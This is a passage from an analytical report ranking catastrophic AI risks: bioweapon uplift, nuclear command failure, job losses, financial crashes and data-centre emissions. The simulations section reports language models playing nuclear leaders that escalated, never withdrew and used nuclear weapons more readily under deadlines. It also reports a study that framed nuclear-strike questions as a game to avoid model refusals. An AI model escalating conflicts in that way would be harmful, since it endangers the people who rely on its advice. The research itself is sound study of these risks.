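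One exercise in the same document is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The higher threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce expertise, and in this exercise the model replaced a good deal of it. However, the teams only had to write a plan, and these specialists weren't among the handful of world-leading experts that the threshold refers to.

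### Would the tests catch a sudden advance?

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November model. They show a modest improvement, which Mowshowitz thinks is not enough to cross the higher threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to match the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

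Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. If each model is only a little better than the last, the company can keep finding that nothing decisive has changed. Mowshowitz also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in capability, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

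This is a good objection. Anthropic tests a model with the tools and techniques available at the time, but the jump could come from a technique that someone invents after the release. Scores on other AI tests have stayed low until shortly before an ability appeared, so a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 gives limited reassurance about the next model.

Anthropic has partly allowed for this by restricting access before a model crosses the threshold. It placed extra restrictions on dual-use biology in Mythos 5 and 5.1, even though it judged that neither had reached the higher level. Of the current models, Fable 5.2 is available to the public with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a model were found late to be more dangerous than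 anyone had thought, these restrictions would reduce the damage, provided the safeguards work.

Bioweapon filters haven't always been switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap, ending in April 2026, that the company disclosed in its August risk report. The danger was probably limited because contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, but the lapse occurred at a company that takes this risk more seriously than most.

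The definition of the threshold has also changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the newer wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help make a new weapon. Anyone who bases a ranking on "threshold not crossed" therefore has to specify which version of the threshold they are using.

### How much laboratory skill still limits misuse

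Much of a laboratory worker's skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practising or watching others and find hard to put in writing. Some biosecurity researchers think the need for this knowledge is still the main barrier to misuse, since a chatbot can't give its user manual skill. Others think that AI, instructional videos and laboratory automation are lowering that barrier.

Two past cases give some support to the first view. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks aren't known to have killed anyone. It killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon instead. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced government scientist. These are only two cases, though, and both happened long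 before AI models could help an attacker troubleshoot.

Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence for both sides. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed. But one task that the researchers expected to be difficult, because of the tacit knowledge involved, was much easier than they had thought, even for people without AI. The popularity of YouTube also suggests that beginners can learn some tacit skills without a teacher in the room.

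The trial could underestimate or overestimate what a real attacker could do. Its participants had at most 156 hours, while a determined attacker might spend years. But the participants didn't have to acquire supplies, set up a laboratory in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. In its 2023 assessment, the UK government expected the need for physical supplies to remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks, which the trial couldn't test because it provided the supplies.

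Much of the disagreement arises because people have different attackers in mind. Practical skill is probably still a serious obstacle for a lone beginner. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality already has that skill, and experts rated Mythos 5.1 as most useful for saving time and filling such gaps in expertise. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so it did not test these biologists, who may well be the more dangerous group.

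States have the skill, supplies and money to make biological weapons. Anthropic cites a 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community considers it likely that several states have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state is harder to stop with a filter on a public chatbot, but it also has more to lose from a weapon that could spread to its own people.

There is a little direct evidence of attempts. Anthropic says it blocked requests between December 2025 and August 2026, including one for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). It would be unusual for a terrorist to write a grant application, and scientists sometimes do such research to prepare for natural outbreaks, so the case mostly shows how hard it is to tell an attacker from a researcher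 from a request.

### How well the rankings fit biological weapons

The Center on Long-Term Risk puts biological weapons in its near-term tier. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 21% for each of the two categories that could include biological weapons. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards only 28th of 33 risks over two years, but they were comparing the category with wars, recessions and floods as well as other AI risks.

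The near-term placement is reasonable if it refers to the arrival of the first capable model, since Anthropic already treats its models as able to help with known weapons. It is harder to defend as the date of a catastrophe, because an attack that killed a million people would also require someone with the motive, supplies and practical skill. No public evidence shows that AI has given that skill to someone who lacked it.

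Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would provide the most useful new evidence. The trial would need either many more beginners or participants with some training, whose higher success rates would make a difference easier to detect. If AI tripled the success rate, biological weapons should be ranked as an earlier risk, and with more confidence. If a trial large enough to detect a doubling found no effect, that would suggest practical skill is a greater barrier than many AI researchers assume. A foiled plot in which a model had clearly supplied the missing expertise would be stronger evidence than either result.

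### Four concerns about AI in nuclear command

AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe even if no government lets a computer launch missiles. It could be used much earlier in nuclear command and control, to sort satellite and radar data, estimate an opponent's intentions or suggest responses. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis.

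The oldest worry is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, the system is much better, but about 99% of its alarms are still false.

This improvement could make people trust the system too much. Officers would see a false alarm about once every 27 years instead of every three, so few of those on duty would ever have known the system to be wrong. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it *automation bias*. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in ten thousand, an alarm would be about as likely to be real as false, and officers would have to judge which it was when tensions were already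 high.

They would have very little time to do so. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. AI could give leaders a few more minutes by analysing the data faster, but they would lose that time again if an opponent also used AI to plan and act faster. They may also use up the extra minutes deciding whether to believe an analysis that nobody can explain. Payne cites work by Johnson, who argued that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that rivals use to keep a crisis under control.

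Deterrence also depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. States protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons, for example on submarines or mobile launchers. If AI made hidden weapons easier to find, a state might put its own on higher alert, or give more people or machines the authority to launch them. It might do the same if it mistakenly believed that an opponent's AI could find them.

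Payne mentions recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if it is backed by an automated system, because the other side can't hope that a person will relent. A government that believed this could want to reduce human control, or at least make others think it had.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The two countries were on especially bad terms because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missiles.

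Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm but no proof that it was false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. His main contribution was to check the alarm against knowledge of war and of the system that the satellite data didn't include.

Petrov could disagree with the computer because he had other information and enough independence to use it. An officer in the loop who sees only a computer's assessment and has three minutes to approve it couldn't have done the same. The story is often told as an argument for keeping a human in the loop, but it supports a stricter requirement, that the human be able to judge independently whether the computer is right.

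There is some case for AI, too. Better image analysis might have recognised the sunlight, and an AI system could apply the rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. But engineers have to think of such rules beforehand, and they have few real crises from which a system could learn them. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

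Near misses also give very loose estimates of risk. If there had been 20 false alarms as serious as this one and no launches, that record would be compatible with a launch probability of up to about 14% per alarm. It would be good evidence that the probability isn't as high as 50%, but it isn't enough to conclude that the probability is acceptably low.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can at least observe how models behave in an invented crisis. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender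 to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the player whose move was replaced knew it was unintended.

The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models.

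Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a great deal. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It was also more willing to use nuclear weapons when time was running out. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

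Earlier results were similar. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a study in which five models controlled eight countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, which was sometimes nuclear. Payne also describes a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

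Even the language of the question might affect a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which two fictional countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. The researchers gave the models the same history up to the tenth round and varied only the language. They presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

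That design shows the main weakness of these simulations. In the game, a launch destroys an opponent that can't retaliate, and the attacker wins, so a model that launches may just be playing well. Real leaders face retaliation, the deaths of millions and the judgment of history, which a game can only describe. The game was also built to avoid refusals, so it leaves out part of how the models behave.

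Payne's games are more realistic, since both sides have nuclear weapons, but each model played a national leader. A model is more likely to serve as an adviser, whose suggestions a person can reject. Models newer than these three might also behave differently. The simulations are best read as a reason not to assume that a model's advice will be cautious. They can't be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war.

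### What governments have put in writing

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the final order to the warnings and advice that reach a leader.

The United States and China have agreed on less. These are their two statements:

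| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping |
| Content | People should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Mentions nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Form | Both governments' written accounts of the meeting | Remarks by the US Treasury secretary |

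The 2026 agreement is known mainly through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC after the talks in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), but that is a general principle about AI, not a commitment about weapons.

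As Bessent described it, the newer agreement covers far more decisions than the older one. But it may require less human control over each decision, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

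Neither statement clearly prevents the failure that Petrov's case suggests. A president could keep full control of the launch decision and still base it on a false alarm from an AI system. Neither statement provides for verification, which would be very difficult because no nuclear power wants a rival to inspect its warning systems. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, is not a party to any of these three commitments.

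Written promises still have some value because officials can cite them against a risky proposal at home, and the other side can cite them if it learns of one. The 2024 statement helps a little in both cases, while the 2026 agreement is only as reliable as one official's account of a conversation.

### How well the rankings fit nuclear command failure

The Center on Long-Term Risk puts automated strategic command and control in its intermediate tier, later than biological weapons. The Singapore delegates gave no date for their nuclear scenario, and neither the Delphi study nor the World Economic Forum rates nuclear weapons separately.

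Nuclear command failure is easier to rank by severity than by time-scale. A large nuclear exchange would pass almost every published threshold for a catastrophe within hours. The timing of the risk depends less on progress in AI than on decisions by a few governments, since models good enough to summarise warning data already exist. A government could introduce one next year or refuse to for decades. Placing the risk in the intermediate tier therefore relies on a guess about policy, which is sensible as long as leaders remain cautious.

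The case for moving this risk earlier would be strong if a nuclear power gave AI a role in its warning system without a separate source of information to check it against, or if an AI-generated false alarm reached a head of state. A written commitment by all the nuclear powers to keep people in charge of warnings and advice, as well as launches, would be a reason to lower the estimate of its likelihood, but not of its severity. However, outsiders may not learn of the most important evidence in time to use it. The public learned of Petrov's false alarm only in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had kept it secret.

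## Economic collapse and environmental destruction

Mass unemployment and climate change build up over years and have many causes, so the hardest part of ranking them as AI risks is deciding how much of the harm to attribute to AI. This would be easier for a nuclear launch caused by a false alarm, where investigators could in principle trace the deaths to a few decisions on one night. The share attributed to AI can change a risk's severity rating. If climate change did $10 trillion of damage and AI was responsible for 1% of it, AI's share would be $100 billion, which is the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe. But nearly all of that damage would have happened without AI, so someone who used that as the test might leave AI out altogether.

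### Job losses, crashes and collapse

"Economic collapse" in a list of AI risks can refer to several different harms:

- *Job displacement*: employers need fewer people because AI does some of their work. The economy can keep growing while this happens.
- *A financial crash*: the prices of shares or other assets fall suddenly, and the losses may spread to banks and other lenders.
- *The collapse of an economy*: output and employment fall so far that ordinary life changes for years. In the United States between 1929 and 1933, output fell by more than a quarter, and about a quarter of workers ended up unemployed.

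Job losses caused by AI could lead to economic collapse. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* feared a "slow burn" in which people lose their jobs, tax receipts fall, governments run huge deficits and civil unrest follows. Chin classes such political instability as a second-order effect, an unintended consequence of the original harm. None of these steps is inevitable. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, but that change took a century and other industries absorbed the workers. The danger from AI depends largely on whether it displaces workers much faster than that.

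### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. This estimate comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country has about 31.9 million such jobs instead of 33.4 million, a shortfall of 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

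The researchers found that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed. This is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure because it compares industries over the same period instead of comparing the present with a trend line.

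The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The timing supports their caution. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve was partway through raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in July 2023. ChatGPT had been out for only five months, so few companies could have reorganised their work around AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should also have sped up as models improved, but a single total for three and a half years can't show whether it did.

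Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its chief executive, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, has warned of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". The group was founded on that worry, which gives it a reason to look for job losses, though several of its partners may hope it finds few.

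### Lower wages instead of fewer jobs

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found no detectable effect on employment in data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, measured each occupation's AI use from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They then compared changes in pay and employment after 2023 between occupations that use AI heavily and the others. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, as interest rates might.

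Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, with the largest declines among the lowest earners and no significant effect among the highest. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of at least $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. They suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

The two studies are compatible. Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025, almost a year before the other study came out, and their method could miss a hiring slowdown that affected heavy and light users of AI alike. The Claude usage records come from one company's customers, so they may misrepresent how much an occupation uses AI. Neither study shows that AI has eliminated 1.5 million jobs, and neither rules out a substantial effect.

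Forecasts differ even more. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes one of three Anthropic scenarios, in which a fifth of American white-collar jobs disappear within four years. A fifth of the 31.9 million jobs in the Burning Glass count would be about 6.4 million, which is more than four times the present shortfall and nearly 4% of the American labour force. That is comparable to a severe recession, but far short of the 1930s unless the losses spread to other workers.

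By contrast, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, think the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A country could therefore end the decade with more jobs and still have millions of people who can't get one.

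### AI in trading and AI as an investment

AI could contribute to a financial crash if traders rely on AI systems that all sell at once, or if investors pay too much for AI companies and later decide they are worth less.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms trading with similar AI models could take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making a fall in prices worse. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

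The 2010 flash crash is a precedent for the first of these warnings. According to Chin, one very large sale of futures contracts set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. The crash was sudden, but the danger had built up over years as markets came to depend on these algorithms. Prices recovered within twenty minutes, too quickly for the crash to damage the wider economy.

A fall in the value of AI companies could last much longer. In October 2025 the Bank of England's committee said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the share prices of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched. The five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the highest share in 50 years. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the same month that share prices were heading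 toward the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

The damage from a crash depends heavily on who has borrowed. American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession of 2001 was short and mild. The crash of 2008 did far more harm because banks had lent against assets that lost their value. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI companies were using more debt to pay for data centres, which makes the present boom somewhat more like the one before 2008.

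A crash in AI share prices may not belong in a list of AI risks. Investors would lose money because AI had earned less than they expected, whereas mass job losses would come from AI doing more than people expected. A forecaster who becomes more confident in AI progress should therefore raise the estimate for job losses but might lower the one for a crash, a difference hidden by a ranking with a single entry for economic collapse.

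### How large is $100 billion?

The Delphi rubric describes a financial loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse to global economic collapse". That threshold is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output of about $120 trillion. A $100 billion loss would be a disaster for a small country, whose entire annual output may be less than that, but it would be hard to detect in global statistics if it were spread over the world.

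The IMF's estimate of the loss from a moderate correction, 0.4% of world output, is about $480 billion, nearly five times the threshold. An ordinary recession would therefore qualify as a catastrophe if the rubric counts lost output.

One of the study's experts called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the rubric. The expert thought this was entirely possible even if society as a whole was flourishing. Edlich and Slok's estimate of $28 billion a year in lost wages would also pass the threshold if the losses continued for the survey's five years, because they would total $140 billion. But if Edlich and Slok are right about the cause, much of that money has gone to employers and their shareholders. That part is a loss to the workers and a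 reason to worry about inequality, but it isn't a loss to the economy as a whole.

The panel's 11% chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations, is therefore compatible with fairly ordinary economic trouble. Experts could reasonably have given a much higher number if they took the dollar figure literally, or a much lower one if they took "economic collapse" literally.

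A better argument for calling economic harm catastrophic is that a deep enough slump can bring down governments and lead to wars. The depression of the 1930s helped the Nazis come to power. AI could also make recovery harder than in past slumps if employers no longer needed the workers they had let go. Experts on the panel doubted that mitigations would help much, because AI could automate jobs while enriching its owners in societies where inequality is already entrenched.

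However, governments have much longer to respond to a slow loss of jobs than the half hour a nuclear alarm allows, though how quickly they would act is uncertain. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents, to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Economies have also recovered from very deep slumps, so economic harm usually ranks as less severe if the ranking gives weight to recoverability.

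### Where the rankings place economic collapse

The AI-driven economic collapse that the Singapore delegates called plausible in the near future has not happened so far. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked unemployment and lack of economic opportunity from all causes, not only AI, 13th over two years and 14th over ten. They evidently don't expect it to overtake many other risks later.

The Delphi panel rated inequality and unemployment but had no category for a financial crash. Raman and colleagues list socioeconomic disruption as an intolerable risk, and Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to labour markets in their coverage of AI's systemic risks.

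The evidence supports an early date and, so far, a low severity for job displacement, which may have already begun. A crash in AI shares could happen in any year and would probably cost more than $100 billion. The job and wage figures show no sign that a large economy is close to collapse. A forecaster who placed that outcome in a near-term tier would need to expect either much faster job losses or a crash that spread through the banks.

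### Data centres' electricity and emissions

AI's most direct effect on the environment comes from the electricity that data centres use. The standard figures for this use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on energy. It published its latest forecasts in November 2026, in *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

Data centres' electricity use could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives a total of about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), and reports that AI is the main reason for the rise in emissions. The starting levels in this table come from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, and the emissions figure for 2030 applies the 70% increase to them:

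| | Level in 2024 | Share of world total | Forecast for 2030 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 415 TWh | 1.5% | About 1,000 TWh | About 3% |
| Carbon dioxide | About 180 million tonnes | About 0.5% | About 300 million tonnes | Under 1% |

The 2025 report's central projection for 2035 was about 1,200 TWh, in a range of 700 to 1,700. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly people will adopt AI or how efficient the hardware will become.

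These totals cover all data centres, including those used to store photographs and stream films. The IEA attributed almost half of the growth through 2030 to specialised servers that mainly run AI. AI's share of world emissions is therefore smaller than the table suggests, although it is growing fast.

The harm from the electricity depends on how power companies generate it. According to Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026), the IEA expects that by 2030 coal will supply about half of the power for data centres in China, gas will supply 60% in the United States, and renewable sources will supply 70% in the European Union. The same model can therefore affect the climate very differently depending on where a company runs it.

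Data-centre emissions would have a tiny effect on global temperature. Climate scientists estimate that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Five years of emissions at the 2030 rate would total 1.5 billion tonnes, which would cause less than 0.001°C of warming.

A cluster of data centres can strain one region's power grid or water supply while adding little to global consumption. Experts on the Delphi panel mentioned both problems, as well as conflicts over land. These are good reasons for local regulation, but a water shortage in one district is far less severe than a global catastrophe.

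### Savings, extraction and growth

AI's indirect effects on the environment could be larger than those of its electricity use, and they could be helpful or harmful. AI can help a factory waste less fuel or a grid operator use more wind power. It can also help an oil company find and extract oil more cheaply, which makes it easier for people to burn more oil.

The IEA's 2025 report estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5% (1.4 billion tonnes), more than four times what it expected data centres to emit that year. But the agency presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and noted that nothing was yet driving adoption on that scale. The saving would also shrink if people responded to cheaper energy by using more of it.

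Economic growth could cancel all of the saving. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI makes the world economy 5% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise have been, and that emissions grow in proportion. At today's level of about 38 billion tonnes a year, that would add 1.9 billion tonnes, more than all of the IEA's possible saving. Emissions could fall instead if the extra wealth paid for a faster switch to clean power.

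It is therefore uncertain whether AI will raise or lower total emissions. Raman and colleagues worry that rapid progress in AI may lead people to put short-term profit ahead of long-term sustainability. This concern is about the incentives that AI creates, which data on electricity use doesn't capture.

### What could the experts' 12% mean?

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI by 2030 at 12%, even with pragmatic mitigations. That estimate is hard to reconcile with warming of a thousandth of a degree.

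The experts' written reasons for expecting harm are sensible, but they don't explain how AI could cause a catastrophe within five years. One expert said that large models and heavy infrastructure would keep consuming energy and straining resources. Another thought the environmental risk was already severe without AI, that AI added significantly to it, and that the political situation made it unlikely that anyone would deal with it. A third expert expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with efficient infrastructure and good environmental governance.

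The rubric describes catastrophic environmental damage as "continental-scale devastation to global ecological collapse". The level below it, severe damage, includes the extinction of species. If the experts meant that AI's own emissions would devastate a continent by 2030, their 12% estimate is far too high. Some may have rated the whole environmental crisis to which AI contributes. That would make the figure easier to understand, but it would no longer be an estimate of the risk from AI.

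Others may have measured the harm in dollars. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. If data centres' annual emissions rise steadily from 180 million to 300 million tonnes over five years, they will total about 1.2 billion tonnes and do about $228 billion of damage, which is above the $100 billion threshold. If AI accounts for a third of that damage, its share is $76 billion, which falls in the gap between the rubric's severe and catastrophic levels.

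This estimate depends more on the price per tonne and the share that the forecaster assigns to AI than on what happens to the environment. Most of the damage would come long after 2030, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The survey covered only harm within five years, and its financial column includes only direct losses, so a strict reader would exclude nearly all of this damage.

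Only 34 experts rated this risk, so a few very worried people could also have raised the average. In a hypothetical case where four experts put the chance at 80% and the other 30 put it at 3%, the mean would be 12%.

### Should environmental harm be on the list?

Chin includes environmental harm among six catastrophic AI risks, partly because its structure differs from the others. The hazard is a data centre that uses a lot of energy, rather than a dangerous ability in a model, and no single event triggers the harm. Most of the people harmed have no part in building or selling AI. Chin notes that the 200 leading digital companies already produce 0.8% of energy-related emissions.

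Chin draws a historical parallel with the damage that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners did to the ozone layer. Each appliance did little harm, but together they contributed to a worldwide rise in skin cancer. Scientists proposed the mechanism in 1974, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals. The case shows that harm can be serious without any single disaster, and that governments can act on it.

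The parallel is weaker on attribution, because those chemicals were a main cause of the ozone damage, whereas data centres produce under 1% of carbon emissions. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, but the paper's causal path ends with "environmental harm" and does not show how data centres would lead to harm on that scale. Chin criticises other accounts for this kind of omission.

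Several frameworks omit environmental risks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) covered them, but the second is limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It leaves wider concerns such as bias, privacy and the environment to other assessments, including those of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Raman and colleagues also leave environmental risks out of scope, although they say in a footnote that people shouldn't dismiss them. They suggest tracking energy use, water use and emissions, and weighing AI's benefits before judging its environmental impact intolerable.

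Company frameworks have a more practical reason, which is that they rely on capability tests, and testing a model's skill in biology or hacking doesn't show how power companies generated its electricity. A weak model used by a billion people could do more environmental damage than a highly capable one used by a few researchers. Cleaner power and more efficient data centres would reduce the harm from both.

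Leaving the environment out of these frameworks is therefore reasonable as long as someone else is responsible for it. Climate policy already covers power stations, whatever their customers do with the electricity. The omission becomes a problem if energy officials and AI officials each assume that the other group is responsible for data centres.

The strongest reason to keep the environment on the list is that harm to it can be very hard to undo. While a country can rebuild its economy in a decade, nobody can bring back an extinct species, and removing carbon dioxide from the air is slow and expensive. This is a reason to act early even if AI's share is small, and also to act on every other source of emissions, most of which are larger.

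### Where the rankings place environmental destruction

The Singapore delegates listed accelerated global warming among their most catastrophic scenarios but gave it no date. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked critical change to Earth systems, from all causes, 24th over two years and 3rd over ten. Only the Delphi panel estimated AI's contribution separately, and its estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the physical evidence.

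The World Economic Forum's long time-scale suits climate change, but its high ranking of climate change doesn't apply to AI's contribution. The environmental harm from AI's data centres is already occurring and growing quickly, but it is still a small share of the total. AI's contribution would rank higher only if its indirect effects were large, for example if AI-driven growth raised the world's emissions by several per cent. The IEA's estimate of the emissions AI could save is about as large, so uncertainty about the indirect effects could also justify leaving AI's contribution off a list of catastrophes.

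## Risks that interact, build up slowly or come from loss of control

Climate damage is hard to place on a grid of severity and time-scale because AI is only one of its causes. Other risks are hard to place because one disaster makes another more likely, because many small harms add up, or because experts disagree about whether the harm could happen next year or will never happen.

### From a break-in to a nuclear crisis

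RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), they added that this could change if states used AI models in launch decisions, or if AI gained unauthorised access to the systems. Unauthorised access would link cyberattacks to nuclear command failure, which rankings usually list as separate risks.

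Suppose someone breaks into a network that supplies data to a nuclear warning system during a tense dispute between two nuclear powers. Officers can no longer be sure their data are genuine. Their government suspects that its rival is preparing an attack, so it puts its weapons on higher alert. A false alarm that officers would have dismissed a month earlier is now much more dangerous.

Ranked separately, each part of this chain looks less serious than the whole. The break-in kills nobody and might cost a few million dollars to repair, which counts as "substantial" on the Delphi rubric. A nuclear launch would be catastrophic, but an expert might consider it very unlikely because of the safeguards, without accounting for the break-in that weakened them.

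Separate probability estimates are misleading too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over five years there is a 20% chance of a serious crisis between the two powers and a 20% chance of a break-in. If these were independent, the chance of both at once would be at most 4%. But a crisis gives each government a strong reason to look inside the other's systems. If a crisis raises the chance of a break-in to 60%, the chance of both is 12%. If one such case in twenty ended in a launch, the chance of a launch this way would be 0.6%, three times the 0.2% that multiplying the separate estimates would give.

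A ranking can also omit the chain. Cyber experts may leave out the nuclear deaths because these belong under another heading, while nuclear experts consider only faults in the warning equipment. Improving the network's security might then look like routine maintenance, although it would reduce the risk of nuclear war. If both groups include the chain, the ranking counts it twice.

Races between companies or states cause a similar problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes them as making every other AI risk more likely and more severe. The Delphi study ranks competitive dynamics as a separate risk, alongside the weapons and cyberattacks that a race could encourage. An expert who expects a race to lead to a disastrous cyberattack has to decide whether to give the points to competitive dynamics, cyberattacks or both.

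### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions instead of ranking the risks. This table compares cyberattacks with geopolitical risk, by which Chin means that a race to develop AI could raise tensions between states until they go to war. Chin writes "variable" where a dimension isn't especially relevant to the risk.

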